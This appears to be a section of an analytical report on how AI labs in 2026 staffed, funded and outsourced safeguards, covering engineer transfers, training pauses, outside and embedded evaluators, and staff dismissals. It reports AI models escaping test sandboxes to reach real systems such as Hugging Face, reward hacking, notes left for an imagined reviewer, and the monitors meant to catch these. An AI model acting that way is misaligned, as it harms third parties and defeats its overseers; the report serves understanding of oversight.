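If OpenAI's reorganisation weakened its safeguards, it probably did so by reducing someone's authority, because the company kept the researchers and there were no reports that it had cut their computing power. Outsiders don't know whether Jain can stop a launch, or whether the head of Preparedness could have. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the reported change, so someone there could still stop a release on safety grounds.

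DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google planned to transfer a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, which builds its models, to the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

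Some Google staff worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Risks could be harder to spot because people who work outside DeepMind may hear about a new model later and know fewer of the engineers who can explain it. The team could become more or less independent. Its managers will no longer be responsible for releasing Gemini on time, which should make it easier for them to report bad news. But they will work for an organisation that has to defend Google to governments, and reporting a dangerous capability could make that job harder.

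The transfer itself doesn't reduce the team's headcount, and there is no report that the team lost computing resources. But it could lose early access to models and influence over DeepMind's decisions. If the team can delay a Gemini release, it may be more independent in global affairs than it was inside DeepMind. If it can only advise, DeepMind's managers may find its advice easier to ignore coming from another part of the company.

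## What happened when labs moved engineers to safeguards in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved engineers from other work to security, going further than Google, which planned to change whom a safety team reports to. These transfers are the best available evidence of how much engineering time safeguards take from other projects, because moving engineers interrupts their existing work. Neither company has said what the interrupted work would have earned, so any estimate of the cost has to be indirect.

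### Anthropic's freeze and transfer in the spring

In April 2026, Anthropic froze its production training environments for about a month and, separately, moved engineers from products to security. It took both steps well before it learned in July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic froze the environments because it had a backlog of unchecked ones and saw signs that faulty ones were already affecting its models. In February it had thrown away three days of training on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun leaving notes in its code for a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and it was piling up disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach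 a model to hide its real reasoning. The cause was wrong settings in software where messy code had built up.

During the freeze, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them, while the quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. Every repaired environment had to pass the new review before Anthropic would train on it again. Much of this safeguard work fell to people who usually did capability work and never changed teams, so a head count of safeguard staff would not include them.

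Some of the engineers' safeguards work also helped capabilities. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of environments for faults that included broken tasks, and a model learns little from a task that doesn't work. Better training later probably made up for part of the month the company lost.

Anthropic transferred engineers because its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough that well-resourced attackers would want to steal it, staff were using large numbers of autonomous agents, and the company kept adding infrastructure. In early April the team started a company-wide security effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary.

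About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left work on reinforcement learning or pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of text. Product teams paused most new features. Among other things, the engineers retired old configurations, made internal services verify each other's identity, and made unexpected behaviour on the company's machines easier to see.

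Anthropic set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Such criteria protect a safeguard project from the next product deadline, because a manager can't take the engineers back until the team has met them. But the company didn't say what the criteria were, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

The criteria evidently had a gap, because Anthropic says the effort missed its evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The break-ins it reported in July happened in those evaluations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

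The checks on training environments let some problems through too. Automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and the environments stayed in training. Adding reviewers would help if the existing ones were rushed, but not if they were using the wrong standard. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

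After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the action runs. By Anthropic's account, the transfer of the 150 engineers had begun three months earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* mentions the engineers right after the pauses, which could give the impression that the incidents prompted the transfer.

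### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI moved engineers to safeguards after several of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability. The models, running with reduced safeguards, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and reached the internet. OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

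The activity that led to the breach had begun in May, but OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI monitored its tests less closely than some of its other work. It concentrated on large training runs and its own staff's use of its best models because it considered these riskier.

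*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages from this exchange, which are better evidence than memory alone. According to the employees, OpenAI added no protections afterwards. A spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously.

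The executives' reported answer was about the release date, but OpenAI may also have been short of engineering time. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites three people who said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. Regular reviews, which OpenAI says it now carries out, take skilled people away from other work.

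Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

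OpenAI said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but put no figure on either. It estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored, so activity that occupied 1,000 GPUs would require another 200 for monitoring. Unlike a transfer of engineers, this extra computing is needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

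A pause also delays people who aren't reassigned, because everyone working on a paused training run has to wait for it to resume. OpenAI limited the delay by pausing only part of its work. Most research and nearly all product development continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most advanced models. Its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and a review had found earlier undetected unauthorised access. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* dates this pause to 28 September and calls it the second in three months, but Frenkel and colleagues say OpenAI announced it the week before. On Monday 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and The Insider may have merged the two announcements.

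### When did OpenAI move its production engineers?

Between the two pauses, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers, who build and run the systems its customers use, to security. In Stratechery's September interview, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman confirmed the size of the transfer but not when it began or how long it would last. The Indian Express dates the transfer to August and attributes it to Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development.

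The August date comes from one unnamed person, but it fits the other evidence. Brockman recorded the interview before the company announced Astra, and said OpenAI was only now talking about the transfer publicly. *The Defender's Window*, a post he wrote in August, had described at length how the company was protecting itself but didn't mention the transfer. He may have written the post before the transfer happened, or left it out.

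OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* probably describes the same effort. The company declared an internal "code red" and assigned more than 250 people from its security, product and research groups to find and fix weaknesses in over 100 service areas. This work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. Brockman described the transfer's priority in almost the same words, though OpenAI hasn't said that the transfer and the code red were the same effort. If they were, and about 250 people took part, the company moved at most about 250 production engineers and had no more than about 1,000 in total.

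On the first day, staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. Some may have been duplicates, since 37% of all reported issues were. But if a company can fix an urgent problem in a day, the problem probably stayed open because nobody had made time for it. The first engineers on the sprint may therefore have contributed much more than the average engineer on it, as in the ten-engineer example. These quick fixes are evidence of earlier understaffing, although the company might have fixed the same problems without new people if its priorities had been clearer.

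| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Early April 2026 | Probably August 2026 |
| Who moved | About 150 product engineers, and some researchers | A quarter of production engineers |
| Work interrupted | Most new product features, and some research | Not disclosed |
| Reason the company gave | Exposure to attack was growing faster than defences | AI can now find flaws that attackers will soon be able to exploit |
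| What had already gone wrong | Faults in training, but no known break-in by its models | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Return to earlier work | Most teams met their exit criteria by early summer | Not disclosed |

OpenAI's transfer of engineers did not prevent the failure that led to the September pause. The engineers may have had too little time or been securing other systems. Brockman spoke of "securing ourselves", which could mean the software behind ChatGPT and the company's internal tools. The sandboxes where researchers train and test models may have been a separate project with different staff.

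### What did the transfers cost?

If 150 Anthropic engineers spent the twelve weeks from early April to the end of June on security, they gave it about 35 engineer-years. The earlier estimate that a capability engineer is worth $3 million to $7 million a year to Anthropic would put the forgone work at roughly $100 million to $240 million. That estimate used invented numbers, so this one is only a guess at the scale. It also leaves out the researchers who moved and the staff who repaired training environments. Anthropic didn't lose all of this value permanently, since engineers can build a postponed feature later.

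The company had about 2,000 employees in September 2025 and 5,300 a year later, so the 150 engineers were between 3% and 8% of its staff. They were a larger share of its product engineers, which is why the company delayed most new features.

Anthropic's sales show no sign of the interruption. Its third-quarter results imply that it took in about $11.6 billion between April and June, a rate of $46 billion a year. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. If new features had been essential to short-term growth, pausing most of them for weeks should have visibly slowed that growth. The company therefore probably lost little revenue in those months compared with how much it gained.

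But the pause could still have cost Anthropic a lot of money. Suppose its run rate would have reached $68 billion without the pause, instead of $65 billion. (The $68 billion is invented.) Anthropic would have been giving up $3 billion a year even as its sales rose steeply.

The timing also makes the sales figures hard to interpret. Customers in May were paying for models Anthropic had trained and features it had built before the freeze. A feature that engineers would have finished in May might not have brought in much money until the autumn. The environment freeze would have taken even longer to affect sales, because a month without new environments matters only once the model that would have trained on them is released.

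Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when a delayed effect might appear. If weaker models were part of the reason, the month-long freeze on training environments could have contributed. Many other things could also have slowed growth, and no public evidence shows which of them did.

Anthropic may also have lost little by moving product engineers to safeguards, because a shortage of computing capacity may have limited its sales in the spring, as it did in the third quarter. A company that can't serve all its existing customers gains less from a feature that attracts more of them. A lab with spare computing capacity and too few customers would give up more by making the same transfer.

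Besides security, the transferred engineers worked on reliability and privacy. Customers care about both, so some of the engineers probably helped sales directly. The transfer therefore doesn't show what a lab would give up by moving 150 engineers to work customers never see, such as dangerous-capability tests.

OpenAI's sales were flat between September and November, after it moved engineers to safeguards, while Anthropic's rose during its own transfer. OpenAI also paused training and cancelled a launch in those months, so the difference in sales doesn't show that its transfer cost more. Internal schedules would be better evidence than revenue for both companies. If a lab published how many weeks late each postponed feature came out and how much the feature then earned, outsiders could estimate the cost of a transfer fairly well.

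### Did the labs act on foresight or after an incident?

Anthropic mostly acted on foresight. It expected attackers to target Mythos and strengthened its defences before any break-in it has disclosed. The environment freeze was partly a reaction to known problems, namely reward hacking and the accidental training on chains of thought. Anthropic had an obvious reason to emphasise how early it had acted when it published its account on 31 August, but it also admitted what the effort had missed, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

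OpenAI almost certainly moved its engineers in large part because its own agents had breached another company only weeks earlier. In August, Brockman wrote that the attack showed "we underestimated" what the models could do. But he described the transfer as a response to a "proactive incident", meaning that a company should treat its own security as an emergency before an attacker forces it to.

In the interview, Ben Thompson of Stratechery pressed Brockman on why OpenAI hadn't done this before. Brockman replied that a couple of months earlier, the company would have been searching for flaws with much less capable models and would have made much less progress. He added that early in the year OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to design a highly secure sandbox, and that they had built it. He didn't say whether the July tests ran in it.

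The closer monitoring of tests that OpenAI's employees had asked for didn't depend on Astra. Waiting for better models makes some sense if the work is searching a huge amount of code for unknown flaws, but models good enough to find flaws existed by July. That month, researchers at the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI paid them $6,500 for reporting the weakness.

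A late transfer doesn't always mean that a company had too few people on safeguards before. Suppose a more capable model doubles each safeguard engineer's value to the company in the ten-engineer example. A third safeguard engineer would then add 8 instead of 4, while the eighth capability engineer still adds 6, so the company should move one person to safeguards, even though two was the right number before the new model arrived. Anthropic's explanation for its transfer fits this pattern well. OpenAI's fits it less well, because its employees had asked for more protection before the breach and because so many urgent problems took only a day to close.

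### Have the engineers gone back?

Most of the engineers Anthropic moved to safeguards have probably returned to their previous work, since most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer. In August the company said it was "redoubling" its security efforts, but it did not announce a second transfer.

OpenAI has not said whether its engineers returned to their usual work. It refers to the sprint as a past event, and The Indian Express reports that the company was later planning its "next internal security sprint". Both suggest that the first sprint had ended and that at least some engineers had gone back, though they could have stayed on security while the company prepared to add others.

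A sprint can clear a backlog of security flaws, but the backlog will grow back if new flaws appear faster than the permanent staff can fix them. Suppose 30 new flaws appear each week and the permanent staff can fix 20. Ten weeks after a sprint that fixes 100 extra flaws, the backlog is back to its old size and managers have to interrupt product work again. To avoid this, a lab has to keep more engineers on security permanently or reduce the number of new flaws. Anthropic tried to reduce them by making every new training environment follow a common specification, which should keep saving reviewers time long after the product engineers have returned to their usual work.

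## Which safeguard work can outsiders do, and what does it still cost the lab?

A lab could pay another organisation to do some of its security work instead of keeping more of its own engineers on it. If its own engineers are worth most on capabilities, the lab gains by buying safeguards from people whose other work is worth less. Suppose a lab engineer's time is worth $100,000 a week in capability work, roughly the rate of the engineer in the earlier example who could save $5 million in a year. (The costs and working times in this part are invented.) She could build a monitoring system in 40 weeks. An outside engineer would need 60 weeks, but his time costs only $10,000 a week. Building the monitor itself would cost the lab $4 million of capability work, while buying it would cost $600,000. On these figures the lab should buy the monitor even though its own engineer would build it faster,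 because the outsider has what economists call a comparative advantage in building it.

Labs do more than capability work themselves, although by the same reasoning they should buy nearly everything else. The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that buying also has costs, because someone has to find a supplier, negotiate a price and write a contract. A company does a job itself when organising it internally costs less than dealing with an outsider.

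Oliver Williamson later worked out which jobs are expensive to buy. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he gives most weight to investments that lose much of their value outside one business relationship. Suppose a supplier spends a year fitting a monitor to one lab's training software. No other lab can use the result, so the lab can press for a lower price once the work is done. But only the supplier knows how to maintain the monitor, so it could raise its fee later. A detailed contract would protect both sides if they could foresee their needs, but a lab that keeps rewriting its training software can't foresee much. Williamson's theory therefore predicts that companies will keep such work in-house and buy work that a supplier can sell to many customers.

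### A monitor that takes 40 weeks to build

When a lab buys a safeguard from outsiders, the largest burden may be the staff time needed to connect, check and maintain it. Suppose a lab would need 40 engineer-weeks to build its own monitor and run it for a year. If it bought one instead, its engineers would still spend 12 weeks connecting the monitor to the lab's systems, 6 on a security review and 4 on upkeep. That totals 22 engineer-weeks, so buying would save 18 of the 40.

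At $100,000 a week, the lab should pay at most $1.8 million. A manager who forgot about integration might agree to pay $3 million, leaving the lab $1.2 million worse off than if it had built the monitor. The supplier's costs are $600,000, so any price between $600,000 and $1.8 million leaves both sides better off, provided the monitor works as well as one the lab would have built.

If connecting the supplier's monitor took 30 weeks instead of 12, the lab's staff would spend 40 weeks whether they used it or built their own. The lab would then gain nothing, even if the supplier's monitor were free.

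The cost of integration also depends on which engineers do it. Any good engineer might be able to build a monitor, but connecting someone else's may take one of the few people who understand the lab's internal systems. Suppose a week of the first kind of engineer's time is worth $60,000 on other work, and a week of the second kind's is worth $150,000. Building a monitor would then cost the lab $2.4 million in forgone work, while integrating a bought one would cost $3.3 million plus the supplier's fee.

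A supplier with four customers could spread its $600,000 cost over them and charge each one less. Each lab would still need its own 22 weeks to install the safeguard, so a larger market for safeguards lowers their price but doesn't make installation much easier.

### What a lab can buy

Capability tests are among the easiest safeguards to outsource, because many of them require little more than access to the model. A set of questions about dangerous biology works on any lab's model, so a specialist can write it once and reuse it. OpenAI has outsourced some of this testing for years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company named METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) among the outsiders that had tested its o3 model. They received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged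 outside tests of hacking, deception, long tasks without human help, and planning laboratory experiments. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

Labs also pay for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. For Anthropic, that is about $200 million a year, or roughly 1% of what it was spending on computing in the first half of 2026.

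A supplier can also sell test environments to several labs. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, has run hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

General monitoring tools are harder to classify. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, offers Docent, a tool that can help anyone with records of an AI agent's actions analyse its behaviour. Goodfire, an AI research company, works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. OpenAI will use Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The platform may be general, but Goodfire still has to send researchers into OpenAI to use it on models there.

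A lab has more reason to keep the security of its weights in-house. It can buy ordinary security software and hire a company to test its defences. But someone who redesigns its access controls has to know where the weights are, who can reach them and which protections are weak, and every outsider who learns this is another person a thief could bribe.

Checks on training environments depend heavily on a lab's own code. During Anthropic's freeze in April 2026, an outside company would have had to ask the people who built each environment what its task was supposed to teach. Questioning the finished model would not have shown an outsider which settings caused the accidental training on models' reasoning.

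| Work | What an outsider needs | Outside supplier | What the lab still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model, before release | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | Provide access, explain odd results, decide what to do about them |
| Red-teaming | The model and its safeguards | Faculty (Accenture) | Repair the faults |
| Test environments | The model, often with safeguards reduced | Irregular | Check the isolation and watch the runs |
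| General monitoring tools | Records of a model's actions, or its internal workings | Goodfire | Connect the tool and respond to warnings |
| Weight security | Knowledge of the lab's defences | Audits and standard software only | Most of the work |
| Checks on training environments | Training code and records | METR, for one large OpenAI training run | Most of the work |
| Repairs to internal software | The code and the people who wrote it | None on record | Nearly all of the work |

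The pattern fits Williamson's prediction fairly well, although secrecy keeps some work in-house that an outsider would be able to do.

### Outside tests that reached real companies

The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 happened in an outside company's test environment. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names that company as Irregular and says it was also the outside tester involved in incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

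In Anthropic's case, someone had left internet access open by mistake. The models were running without the safeguards that normally block hacking, so that testers could see what the models could do. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they may have kept treating real systems as part of the exercise. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic also blames the models, because they were willing to do harm to finish the task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

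Nobody stopped the models in time. Anthropic usually checked only a sample of test records afterwards, and it began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A lab that checks an outsider's tests less closely than its own saves some integration work, but it may not find out when something goes wrong.

A very rare failure becomes much more likely when testers run a test thousands of times. If each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching a real system, the chance that at least one of 5,000 runs reaches one is 39%. A monitor that stops 95% of those attempts reduces that chance to about 2.5%.

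Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to do the following:

- Run hacking tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
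- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes outside those limits.

These rules put most of the extra work on the testers, who may raise their prices to cover it. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic's staff will also have to work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. In the 40-week example, this is like adding several weeks to the security review.

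The incidents aren't evidence that outside testing is generally more dangerous than a lab's own. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown flaw in a sealed sandbox, so correct configuration alone wouldn't have contained them. Anthropic also found that models had made use of faulty settings in its internal sandboxes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

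The incidents do show that a lab can't hand over responsibility along with the work. Irregular ran the environment, but Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and had to examine its own. When Anthropic hired Accenture, it said that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

### Why evaluators want to work inside the labs

An outsider who sees only a model's answers can't check how a lab trained it or whether the lab's monitoring works. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR therefore got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which unpublished information it could disclose.

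In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to going further by using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, but an evaluator can read that material and tell the public what they conclude. This reason would apply even if a lab had more engineers than it needed, because its own staff can't give an independent opinion of it.

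That opinion is less credible if the evaluator depends on the lab. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. On the day the companies announced their deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators that have no other significant business with the labs. Accenture probably wouldn't qualify, because the two companies had already announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, though that doesn't make its technical findings wrong.

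METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and was to use its own funds for its work at Anthropic. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even when an evaluator doesn't charge, the lab has to provide computing, equipment and the time of people who can answer questions.

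### How much access have they received?

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees like colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

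METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower levels of access. At the lowest, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish its results. Limiting access saves staff time and protects secrets. A biologist who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice may not need the company's training records.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo will put a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Outsiders can check training in this way only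 with records from inside the lab.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, starting in early December, under which Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and review selected safety tests. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

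| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools similar to those of internal risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, and others once Apollo has told OpenAI | Approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
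| Publication | No prior approval, but limited redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

OpenAI's programme doesn't give assessors the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. She said that employees help an evaluator find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

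Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors see. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published conditions support its main criticism. Those conditions also limit OpenAI's power to hide a bad result. Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

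Giving outsiders more access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on internal data and staff interviews. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges the company "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

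McCandlish's reasons are sensible, but readers have to trust METR on the points they would most want to check. METR did learn something from the access, since Mowshowitz reports that its team hadn't expected such a large acceleration. The study began before Anthropic's embedded programme and was separate from it, so it doesn't test the new publication rules.

### What access costs the lab

The people who can best answer an evaluator's questions are often those a lab most wants to keep on other work. If each of Apollo's six evaluators needed three hours a week from OpenAI's researchers, four months of evaluation would take about 300 hours of the researchers' time. That is nearly eight engineer-weeks, worth $0.8 million at the rate in the 40-week example. A lab can reduce this cost by limiting conversations, but the evaluators may then spend days working out something an engineer could have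 explained in ten minutes.

Restrictions take staff time too. OpenAI has to approve people, consider requests and read reports before publication. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so someone at OpenAI has to check each statement that Apollo can't establish independently. Open access avoids some of these steps but probably leads to more conversations. Neither company has published figures showing which arrangement takes more staff time.

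Giving outsiders access also adds security risk. If all six METR employees at Anthropic had accounts that could reach a model's weights, and each account had the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a break-in used earlier, the overall yearly chance would rise by at most 0.6 percentage points. They may not need that access for most of their work. Six more people are a small addition to a company with thousands of employees, but the risk would grow if every lab admitted dozens of organisations.

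Short visits demand less of the lab but weaken the evaluation. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher had only two days at OpenAI at first, and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of it themselves, though Greenblatt also thought researchers lacked good methods for understanding large groups of agents.

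In October, METR proposed much more access for future assessments. Ideally, its researchers could use a lab's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than this.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports both sides' accounts.

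Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He said this came with the implication that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and hadn't been able to get it removed. The three called the stated reasons pretexts and said OpenAI was punishing people who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

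OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader denied that the company fires people for raising concerns and agreed "strongly" with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

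The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In the statements KJZZ reports, OpenAI doesn't identify the information or who received it. The former employees know what they did, but each has a reason to describe it favourably. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company might enforce a real rule more strictly against staff it already found troublesome.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That didn't happen, and METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. But the former employees also warned that colleagues would become afraid to speak to outsiders. If they are right, evaluators will learn less in the same number of days, even if a lab keeps every written promise about access.

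OpenAI's rules on approved staff and formal confirmation could help with this by making clear what employees may discuss and with whom. They could also make the problem worse, because an engineer who has noticed a fault in a monitoring system may not mention it to an evaluator if the conversation needs the company's permission.

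## Does outside work add to a lab's safeguards or replace its own?

Outside work on safeguards may leave a lab little safer, even when outsiders get all the access they want, because the lab can respond by doing less itself. A lab that follows its commercial interest keeps engineers on safeguards only while they are worth more to it there than on capability work. Once outsiders have done the most useful safeguard tasks, those engineers may be worth more on capability work.

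### How free help can replace a lab's own work

In the ten-engineer example, the lab has eight engineers on capabilities and two on safeguards. The two safeguards engineers do tasks worth 8 and 6 to the company. Suppose a charity does those two tasks for free, and the lab needs no time to integrate the results. The two engineers could then do the next safeguard tasks, worth 4 and 2. But a ninth capability engineer would add 4, so the lab gains by moving one of them to capabilities and skipping the task worth 2. The other stays on safeguards, because a tenth capability engineer would add only 2. Three safeguard tasks get done instead of four, and half of the engineering time the charity freed goes to capability work.

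How much of the help a lab absorbs in this way depends on how fast its returns fall. Let s be the amount by which each additional safeguard engineer is worth less than the one before, and c the same amount for capability engineers. If engineers can divide their time, then for each engineer's worth of outside safeguards the lab gains most by withdrawing this fraction of an engineer from its own:

s / (s + c)

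In the example, s and c are both 2, so the lab withdraws half. If c were 0.5, it would withdraw 80%. A lab with far more engineers on capabilities than on safeguards can probably use one more capability engineer almost as well as the last one it added. That makes c small compared with s, so outside work could replace the lab's own safeguard work nearly one for one.

The charity can even leave the public worse off, if the ninth capability engineer's work exposes outsiders to harm worth more than the 7 that the third safeguard spares them. The same reasoning applies to a safety-minded engineer who takes a job that the lab would otherwise have given to someone equally good.

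No lab has published what it would have spent on safeguards without outside help, so we don't know how much that help changes a lab's own spending. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI brought in more outside evaluators and also moved their own engineers to security, which we wouldn't expect if outside work simply replaced the labs' own. But the same failures and fears may have led to both, and the labs might have moved even more engineers without outside help.

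### When outside work adds to safeguards

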